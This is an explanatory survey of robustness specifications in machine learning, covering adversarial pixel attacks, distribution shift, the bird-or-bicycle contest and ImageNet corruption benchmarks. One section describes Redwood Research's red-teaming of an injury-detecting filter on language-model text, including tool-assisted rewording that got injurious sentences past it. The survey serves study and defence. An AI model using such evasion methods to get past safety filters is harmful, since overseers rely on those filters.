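# Specifying reliability across environments: can threat models capture robustness under distribution shift?

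## What a threat model specifies and how distribution shift differs

In machine learning, a threat model is a statement of which changes a system must withstand and what counts as a failure under them. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers write down what an attacker can do before they claim that a defence works. Machine learning researchers adopted it after they found that imperceptible changes to an image could make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it.

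Distribution shift can cause failures without an attacker. The data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or a delivery robot now works in a city with snow. Users want systems that withstand both attacks and distribution shift, but the best-known precise requirements concern small changes to single inputs. How far such requirements can be extended to changed environments is an open question.

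### Risk, and the assumption behind it

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label $y$ from a fixed list. Its developers choose the parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, often millions of numerical weights) so as to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. What matters is its average over the data distribution $D$, which gives every pair of input and label a probability of occurring. This average is the risk:

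$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

Developers don't know $D$, so they train on a sample from it by minimising the average loss, then measure accuracy on a second sample held back from training. They use this accuracy to forecast performance in use, assuming that the training data, the test data and the data met in use all come from $D$. Under that assumption, 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of only about 0.2 percentage points. The score may describe little beyond the test set if the assumption is false.

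### The attacker who may change every pixel a little

An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to fix the guarantee first and look for a training method afterwards. For each input they define a set $S$ of allowed changes $\delta$, the perturbation set, and let the attacker pick the worst one before the classifier receives the input. The developer then solves

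$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents training. Training minimizes the worst-case risk, which is the largest loss that an allowed change can cause, averaged over inputs. If this risk is close to zero, no allowed attack works, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

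The usual choice of $S$ is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Other sets can also be used. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat model in general as a function that assigns a degree of threat to each pair of input and change, together with a threshold below which the change is allowed.

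A linear classifier shows what the inner maximum does. An "image" of three pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$, has the correct label "positive". The classifier computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$ and returns "positive" when the score is above zero. Here the score is 0.7. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the two pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, so the score falls by $0.1 \times (3+2+1) = 0.6$, to 0.1, and the answer is still right. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the score falls by 0.9, to −0.2, and the answer is wrong.

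A second classifier has the score $2x_1 - 0.6$. Its score on the unaltered image is 0.6, slightly lower than the first classifier's, but at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ it drops by only 0.3 and the answer stays right. Under the common logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, the first classifier has a slightly lower loss on the unaltered image (0.40 against 0.44) but a much higher loss under attack (0.80 against 0.55). Ordinary training on this image would therefore favour the first classifier, while min-max training would favour the second.

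Real images are more vulnerable because they have so many pixels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value, can then move the score by about 0.96. Randomly raising or lowering each value by the same amount would typically move the score by less than 0.02. Testing with random noise therefore reveals very little about how far an attacker can move the score.

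Nobody can read the worst change off a neural network's weights, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. From a random starting point in the ball, the attack takes repeated small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and after each step it moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge. Training then uses the altered images in place of the originals. The evidence that this approximation is good is experimental. The researchers ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. The attack therefore gives an estimate of the guarantee defined by the formula, and that estimate errs on the optimistic side.

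Their own CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. RobustBench is a public leaderboard whose maintainers test published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An early edition listed a model from the same work at 44.04%. In the spring of 2026 the top entry was a 2024 network with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$; its developers had used 300 million extra synthetic images in training. For comparison, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists an ordinary network that scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack.

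Such figures can fall when a model faces a further attack. The second-placed entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but another attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack scores and so still ranks it as the most robust model. His main subject is how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models in this category, that accuracy is on average 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model's. For the 41 models where he could find an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, the gap is 7.9 points. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for protection against one kind of change, and Muthukumar and colleagues observe that progress on the leaderboard has levelled off well short of 100%.

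### When the mix of inputs changes

The joint probability $P(x, y)$ of input $x$ and label $y$ factors as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

- Under covariate shift the inputs change and the relation between input and label stays. A camera takes more of its pictures at night, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
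- Under label shift the labels change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each label look as they did before. In the flu season more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms.
- Under concept shift the relation itself changes. Doctors revise the criteria for a disease, and the same scan now calls for a different diagnosis.

Shifts in practice often mix these. Even a pure covariate shift can lower accuracy considerably without anyone altering an input. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of daytime images and 70% of night images. If 5% of the test images are night images, its measured accuracy is 96.6%. If it is then used in a place where half the images are night images, its accuracy drops to 84%.

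The threat model above cannot represent a distribution shift, because it keeps every altered image within a fixed distance of an original from the test set and leaves the frequencies of the originals unchanged. A shift changes those frequencies and can add images that are far from any original. A classifier could withstand every allowed change to every daytime image and still fail on images taken at night.

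Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog at the highest of five severity levels. The ordinary network, which has no resistance to the pixel attack, classified 74.4% correctly. Three networks trained to resist that attack classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. Resistance to one kind of change can therefore come with lower accuracy under another. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, since adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions that includes fog.

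Enlarging the ball until it includes fog and blur does not work either. Muthukumar and colleagues start from a photograph of a rose hip and apply noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation, each of which alters some pixel value by 240 of the 255 steps. The picture still shows a rose hip. Another change of exactly the same size turns it into a picture of a different class. A ball large enough to hold the first three changes holds the other one too, and a classifier that was stable over the whole ball would have to answer "rose hip" to an image of something else. (Whether real attackers keep to small changes in the first place is a separate dispute.)

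Much of the research therefore treats the two problems separately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers perturbations and distribution shifts in separate parts. The part on distribution shifts includes domain generalization, the task of training a model on data from several distributions so that it performs well on distributions not in the training data.

### One notation for both

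The two problems can still share a notation. In Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, the central object is a kernel $Q$, a rule that assigns to each input $x$ a probability distribution over altered versions of it. The basic robustness of a classifier $f$ at $x$ is the probability that an altered version receives the same label as $x$ itself:

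$$\rho(x) = Q(\{x' : f(x') = f(x)\} \mid x)$$

An overall score then adds up $H(\rho(x))\,G(x)$ over all inputs. The function $G$ sets how much each input counts, usually by how often it occurs, and $H$ sets how strict the score is. If $H$ is 1 when $\rho(x) = 1$ and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ spreads its probability evenly over the $\varepsilon$-ball, then under mild conditions the score is the share of inputs with no adversarial example in that ball, which is the attacker's setting. If instead $H(\rho) = \rho$, the score is the average chance that the label is preserved, and $Q$ may describe fog or a new camera. Inputs that come from $P$ and then pass through $Q$ make up the shifted distribution, written $Q \circ P$.

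Tibo and colleagues deliberately separate robustness from accuracy. A classifier that returns the same label for every input gets the highest possible robustness score, since no change to the input changes its answer. Together, the two measures give a lower bound on accuracy after a shift. Suppose $f$ has accuracy $\alpha$ on the original data, $Q$ changes the true label with probability at most $\eta$, and the classifier's answer changes with probability $\delta$. Then its accuracy on the shifted data is at least $\alpha - \eta - \delta$. For example, if the original accuracy is 95%, the true label has a 1% chance of changing and the answer has a 10% chance, accuracy on the shifted data is at least 84%.

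They call the result "trivial but noteworthy", which seems fair. The bound is only as good as the description of $Q$. One can write any new distribution of inputs in this form by choosing a $Q$ that ignores $x$ and draws directly from the new distribution. But with ten equally common classes, such a $Q$ keeps the true label only one time in ten, so $\eta$ is 0.9 and the guarantee is vacuous. A better $Q$ would map each class to itself, but choosing it requires knowing what the classes look like after the shift. Two of the three kinds of shift also fit badly. A kernel that preserves true labels cannot change how frequent they are, and concept shift falls outside the framework because it assumes a single true labelling.

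### Why some restriction is unavoidable

A learning method, however good, needs some description of the coming distribution shift, as a small example shows.

Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass, labeled 0, or a camel on sand, labeled 1. The user may want the label to identify the animal or the landscape. The training data are identical in both cases, so any learning method produces the same classifier in both.

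Now a photograph of a cow on sand arrives. The correct label is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. Whatever the classifier returns is right in one world and wrong in the other, and the same goes for every input on which A and B disagree. On such inputs the two error rates therefore satisfy

$$e_A + e_B = 1$$

so at least one of them is 50% or more. A coin toss gives exactly 50% in each world, and no method has a better worst case. If only a fifth of the inputs in use are of this mixed kind, the worse of the two overall error rates is still at least 10%. A larger network does not help, and neither do a million more photographs of cows on grass.

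Unlabelled photographs from the new environment do not help either, since they too can be identical in the two worlds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David et al., 2010) proves results of this kind. In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. The paper examines three assumptions: that the two distributions of inputs are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that the relation between input and label is the same in both. If either of the first two assumptions is dropped, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn successfully from the remaining two. The cow on sand is a case where the input distributions differ. In each world the relation between input and label stays the same and a perfect classifier exists, but the training data contained no input on which the two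 features disagree.

Information from outside the training data can determine which of these two worlds is the true one. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough if these are the only two candidates. A statement that the background may change while the label stays the same would also be enough. Such a statement has the form of a threat model whose perturbation set contains every background, however far the resulting image is from the original in pixel distance. It makes the background a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in other environments.

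### The four parts of a robustness specification

To be testable, a robustness specification needs four parts: the conditions covered, the failure criterion, the rule for combining results, and evidence that the conditions match those of actual use. The pixel attack and the fog test use images from the same collection but differ in all four parts.

| Part | Pixel attack at 8/255 | Fog test |
|---|---|---|
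| Conditions covered | Test images, each colour value changed by up to eight steps | 1,000 test images with severe synthetic fog |
| Failure criterion | At least one allowed change leads to a wrong label | The foggy image gets a wrong label |
| Rule for combining results | Worst case for each image, then the average over images | Average over images |
| Evidence of a match with use | Small pixel changes stand in for images that look alike to people | The likeness of synthetic fog to real fog |

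The rule for combining results across environments can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system reaches 95% accuracy in three kinds of weather and 55% in a fourth, while another reaches 80% in all four. The first has the better average, 85% against 80%, but the second has the better worst case, 80% against 55%. Which system is more robust depends on the rule, and the choice of rule depends on how serious a failure in the fourth kind of weather would be.

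The evidence is the easiest part to leave out, because a benchmark produces scores without it. Mądry and colleagues chose the $\ell_\infty$ ball as a rough measure of whether two images look alike, and they named fuller measures of similarity as an important direction for future work. Their argument concerns human perception and leaves open which images a deployed camera will capture, how many will show fog, and how thick the fog will be. Answering those questions requires data collected where the system will be used.

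## Human judges as the definition of failure in the bird-or-bicycle contest

A person who wants to fool a classifier has no obvious reason to keep every colour value within eight steps of the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this objection against more than fifty papers on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Nearly all of those papers gave the attacker a random test image and allowed only small changes to it, and many presented the result as a gain in security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found no convincing example.

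### What attackers are free to do

They proposed starting from the attacker's situation instead, and distinguished five action spaces, or ranges of inputs an attacker can choose from.

| Action space | Starting point | What the input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input drawn from the data | People cannot tell it from the original | No convincing case |
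| Content-preserving perturbation | An input drawn from the data | The content survives | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It seems real to a person | A voice command hidden in a television advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

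People who pirate boxing matches have to get their streams past a program that compares them with the copyrighted broadcast. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers who send their text as an image create that image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The voice command is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues admit, because it depends on the device not confirming the command aloud and on someone being in the room who might become suspicious.

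Papers on defences often mention an attacker who puts subtle marks on a stop sign to make driverless cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Wind also blows signs over, so the car has to cope with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it. A requirement that the car handle a missing sign would therefore cover both the attack and the accident.

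Resistance to small changes still matters. An attacker under the broader rules may also submit a slightly altered photograph of a bird, so a classifier that gets it wrong fails under those rules too. The objection is that passing the narrow test gives little evidence of passing the broad one.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first. If the attacker chooses a procedure without regard to the defender's model, the inputs it produces have a fixed distribution. The attack then amounts to a distribution shift that the defender can study in advance by collecting samples and training on them. If the defender has to publish a model first, the attacker can adapt to it, so there is no fixed distribution to train on.

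### The rules of the contest

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which the defender moves first and the attacker may submit any image. A defence is a program that takes an image and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its source code and trained weights.

Let $U$ be the set of images that every human judge confidently gives the same label, and write $h(x)$ for that label. An image $x$ breaks the defence $f$ if

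$$x \in U, \qquad f(x) \neq \text{abstain}, \qquad f(x) \neq h(x)$$

One such image is enough to defeat a defence. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks, and the other half to attackers.

At least three judges look at each image. They answer separate questions about birds and bicycles, and a judge who picks "definitely yes" also states that they are confident no other judge will guess "no". The bird or bicycle must be real, complete and unobstructed, and must take up at least half of the image. A photorealistic computer rendering qualifies, but a painting or a toy does not. If any judge is unsure, the image is excluded. A defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

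A program that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the rules set an entry test on ordinary photographs from a private collection. The proposal words the test in two ways. One version requires 80% accuracy, while the other lets the program abstain on a fifth of the photographs but requires it to be right on the rest. A program that answered everything and got 20% wrong would pass only the first version. It would soon lose the contest, since an attacker would only need to find another ordinary photograph that it got wrong.

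### The warm-up

The organisers first wanted a defence to withstand three known attacks. SPSA makes small pixel changes, guided by how the model's output responds to trial changes. A spatial attack searches through rotations and shifts. The boundary attack moves along the border between the two answers to find an image close to the original.

The project's public repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results at 80% coverage, meaning that each model answers 80% of the images. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 100% on clean images and 92.2% under the spatial attack, but only 1.6% under SPSA and 4.0% under the boundary attack. Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li entered a defence in January 2019 that scored at least 95% under every attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted one that scored 100% throughout.

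The organisers also ran a version with two kinds of handwritten digits. A small network trained with the projected-gradient method of Mądry and colleagues had 100% accuracy on clean digits and 0% under the spatial attack. Its training had covered small pixel changes, but a slight rotation changes many pixels by a large amount.

Brown and colleagues had warned that a perfect warm-up score might mean little, and they published a sham defence to show this. It adds random noise to the image, then rounds the model's output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding removes the small changes in output that SPSA relies on. Both attacks fail, although the underlying network is no better. This doesn't show that Qin and Uesato's defence was a sham. The full contest, in which attackers could study the defence and invent new attacks, was meant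 to settle such doubts.

The full version of the contest appears never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying Qin and Uesato's claim and "preparing to launch" it, according to a copy of the project's front page on Ecosyste.ms (*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). The repository's entry in a public index, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, was updated in December 2025 and still gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last code change. So neither this defence nor any other has a result from the 90-day test.

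### What human judges add and what they cost

The contest remains useful as a specification. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* presents human labelling as the step that allows arbitrary images. Human labelling removes the need to choose a distance and solves the rose hip problem from the previous section. If an attacker alters a picture of a bird until it shows a bicycle, the judges call it a bicycle, and the model should too.

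The requirement also covers many distribution shifts. If a defence makes no confident mistake anywhere in $U$, then for every distribution $Q$ over images in $U$

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[f(x) \neq h(x) \text{ and } f(x) \neq \text{abstain}\big] = 0$$

This holds for photographs taken at night, in snow or with a camera that doesn't exist yet, as long as people can tell what is in them. But it also holds for a model that abstains on every photograph taken in snow. The entry test limits abstention only on ordinary photographs, so a winning defence could be safe but useless in a new environment.

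Checking the requirement is much harder than stating it. With the pixel ball, a computer can check whether an image is allowed by subtracting one image from another, and it can search the ball automatically. For $U$, three people have to judge whether an image belongs. A proof about all of $U$ would need a mathematical description of every unambiguous bird and bicycle, with the right label for each, and anyone who had that would already have solved the classification task. The only available evidence is that attackers have tried and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and effort.

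Judging is also slow and expensive. The rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. If twenty teams had used their full allowance for 90 days, the judges would have had to give at least 54,000 verdicts.

The restriction to unambiguous images excludes many cases that matter in practice. A cyclist half hidden behind a parked van and a distant bird are both outside $U$. A photograph of a lorry is also outside $U$ because it shows neither class, so a model can label it a bicycle without that counting as a failure.

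Later researchers have automated the attacker's side. For example, *AdvDiffuser* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce unrestricted adversarial images, and reports that training on them improves resistance to attacks not used in training. It relies on automatic scores of similarity and image quality to show that the images are inconspicuous. This is much cheaper than asking people, but it again substitutes a measure of distance for human judgement.

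### Answering only where every candidate agrees

The contest lets defenders decide when their model should abstain but gives them no method for deciding. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes one from learning theory for a restricted case. It assumes realizability, meaning that some classifier $h^*$ in a fixed class $H$ labels every input correctly. The learner keeps every classifier in $H$ that makes no mistake on the training data. Since $h^*$ is among them, any label they all agree on must be correct. Where two of them disagree, either could be $h^*$, so the learner abstains. The inputs on which all the remaining classifiers agree form the agreement region, and no learner can guarantee correct answers on a larger region.

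Suppose a sensor reading is dangerous at or above some unknown threshold. The training readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 0.5. The highest safe reading in the training data is 0.48 and the lowest dangerous one is 0.51. Every threshold between these two values fits the data, so the learner abstains between them and answers everywhere else. On new readings from the same distribution, it abstains 3% of the time.

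At a second site the readings are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The learner now abstains on 15% of them, but all its answers are still correct. At a third site every reading lies between 2 and 3, a range with no training data. The learner always answers "dangerous" there and is always right, provided that a single threshold separates safe from dangerous readings.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, so a distribution shift can't make a guaranteed answer wrong. It can only change how often the learner answers. To measure this, Balcan and colleagues compare the training distribution $P$ with the new distribution $Q$ through a disagreement coefficient:

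$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r \geq \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr_Q\big[\mathrm{DIS}(B_P(h^*, r))\big]}{r}$$

The set $B_P(h^*, r)$ contains the candidates that differ from $h^*$ on at most a fraction $r$ of the training distribution, and $\mathrm{DIS}$ stands for the inputs on which at least two of them disagree. A large coefficient means that candidates which look almost the same in training disagree often in the new environment. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of how many different labellings its candidates can produce. With at least $\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ training examples, where $c$ is a constant, the expected share of inputs from $Q$ that the learner answers is at least

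$$1 - \Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)\cdot\varepsilon - \delta$$

For the second site, candidates within $r$ of the true classifier have thresholds between $0.5 - r$ and $0.5 + r$. They disagree on an interval of width $2r$, which contains a share $2r/0.2 = 10r$ of the new readings, so the coefficient is 10. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the learner answers at least 89% of the readings at this site. On the training distribution, where the coefficient is 2, it answers at least 97%.

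The same learner can also report how large an attack it can tolerate. If it receives a reading of 0.70, every reading within 0.19 of that value lies in the agreement region and has the same label. Its answer is therefore correct even if an attacker has moved the original reading by less than 0.19.

If $H$ contains both the animal classifier and the landscape classifier from the previous section, this learner abstains on the cow on sand.

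The learner's reliability depends on realizability, the assumption that some candidate is perfect. If readings above 2 were safe at the third site, the learner would be wrong every time and would give no warning. Balcan and colleagues extend the theory to cases where no candidate is perfect by keeping all candidates with a training error up to a chosen limit. The learner's answers then agree with every candidate it keeps, which helps only if the candidate one would trust is among them.

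The method is also hard to apply to neural networks. A large enough network can fit the training photographs and still give almost any new photograph either label, so if $H$ contains all such networks, the candidates agree on hardly anything and the learner almost always abstains. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement the method efficiently for neural networks. So for photographs of birds, the theory doesn't yet provide the proof that the contest lacked.

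### A filter for descriptions of injury

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the contest proposal, later suggested a similar text experiment to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting experiment. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury, and rejects the sentence if the estimate is above a threshold. The failure that matters is an injurious sentence that the classifier accepts.

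Human judges again decide what counts as an injury, using a written definition. On the most natural reading, the sentence must introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that a known injury is worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as serious as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count. An attacker may word the text in any way that meets the length and format requirements.

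Rejection serves as abstention, and it did little harm here because the language model could generate another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%. The classifier then rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and labellers judged 46% of them injurious. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

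| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The doubling is clear even though the estimates are rough (the 95% confidence interval for the 44 minutes is 31 to 67). Under the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest, however, both classifiers would typically have lost within the hour. Search time is more informative than the contest result because it can show progress before a system is perfect, but it depends on the searchers as well as the classifier. Members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics and found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

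Two misses are too few to show whether training helped or hurt on ordinary text, so the last row of the table rules out only a large change for the worse.

Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary excerpts but on 10.2% of adversarial ones. Contractors had to lower the classifier's score while still describing a real injury, which drove many of them towards borderline cases. In a sample of ten adversarial examples against the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died earlier. The contest would have thrown out any case on which the judges differed, while Ziegler and colleagues asked a third person to decide. A specification based on human judgement therefore needs a rule for disagreement, especially since attackers push inputs towards cases where judges are likely to disagree.

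Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training made the classifier more robust to attacks like those used in training but did not eliminate failures. They asked for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very low failure rates. Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of the project, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results", and referred readers to follow-up experiments.

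In one of these, a researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough for the sentence to pass. In another, the team raised the threshold to 50% and found that the classifier passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier detecting features typical of the contractors' examples, which would make it more likely to flag similar text without making it much better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

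## ImageNet tests that list the changed conditions one by one

Human attackers can try anything, but their results depend on their skill and how long they search. A program that applies a fixed list of changes to every test image gives all models the same test with little effort. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known list of this kind, ImageNet-C. It is a specification by enumeration because it covers exactly the conditions on the list.

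### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C starts from ordinary ImageNet photographs, each of which belongs to one of 1,000 classes. A program alters every photograph in 15 ways.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

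Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 conditions. The program adds random variation where it can, so each photograph gets its own fog. It doesn't look at the classifier, though, and so doesn't search for the fog that would do the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

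Here $C$ is a distribution over corruptions that should approximate how often each one occurs in the real world. The published score is computed differently. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark measures a network's error on each one relative to that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 relative errors, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7, with values from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

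The mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. A camera in a foggy harbour and a camera in a warehouse would need different weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that they considered common, but they didn't measure how common each one is. The benchmark therefore has clear conditions, failure criteria and rules for combining results, but there is little evidence that its mix of corruptions matches what a model would encounter in use.

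mCE can also fall because a network recognizes images better in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fog raises AlexNet's error from 44% to 78% and a newer network's error from 24% to 60%. The newer network has a corruption error of 60/78, or 77%, but fog added 36 points to its error and only 34 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score that compares these increases, which would be 106% here. ResNet-50's actual relative score is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Some architectures improved on both measures. DenseNet-121, for example, has an mCE of 73.4 and a relative score of 92.8, even though it makes more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered images (25.6% against 23.9%).

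As *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out, the list includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations. A developer could also train on the listed corruptions and score well without making the model more robust to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types. They supply four extra corruptions, such as mud or rain spattered on the lens, for developers to check their models with before the final test.

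### Photographs that nobody altered

Other researchers collected new photographs instead. For ImageNetV2, they followed the procedure behind the original test set as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. Researchers can build such test sets without deciding in advance which changes to include, but they can't list exactly what has changed.

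Accuracy drops even on ImageNetV2, the close copy of ImageNet. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, in the ordinary way. It classified 82.6% of images correctly on ImageNet, 71.4% on ImageNetV2 and 64.5% on ImageNet-C.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether models that do well on synthetic changes also do well on natural ones. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary networks, 86 with some measure meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The natural conditions came from seven datasets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and sets of neighbouring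 video frames. People recognise ImageNetV2 photographs about as well as the original ImageNet ones, so impossible images don't fully explain why a classifier's accuracy drops there. On ObjectNet, a substantial drop remains even after accounting for doubtful labels.

One of the seven datasets, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The dataset is hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker models because it was built from ResNet-50's mistakes.

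### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

A more accurate model usually does better under a shift as well, so Taori and colleagues separate the two effects. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy under the shift. They fit a line to the ordinary models, after rescaling both accuracies to log-odds, and use it to predict $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$. With $\beta$ for this prediction, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

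$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose, for example, that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer for every ordinary model. For a model with 80% accuracy on the standard test, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the line predicts 66.7% under the shift. A specially trained model that scores 80% on the standard test and 72% under the shift then has an effective robustness of 5.3 percentage points. Another model scores 90% and 80%. The line predicts 81.8% for it under the shift, so its effective robustness is −1.8 points, although it makes fewer mistakes than the specially trained model in both settings.

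Effective robustness can therefore rise while a model gets worse. To catch this, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy the same model would have there without the special training. If the 80% model in the example started as an ordinary model with 90% accuracy on the original test and 81.8% under the shift, its relative robustness is −9.8 points. Real models trained against small pixel changes showed a similar pattern. On one set of video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points.

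Robustness to synthetic changes mostly did not carry over to ImageNetV2. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on image corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to pixel attacks. Accuracy on some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, better predicted robustness on new datasets, but training on those corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness.

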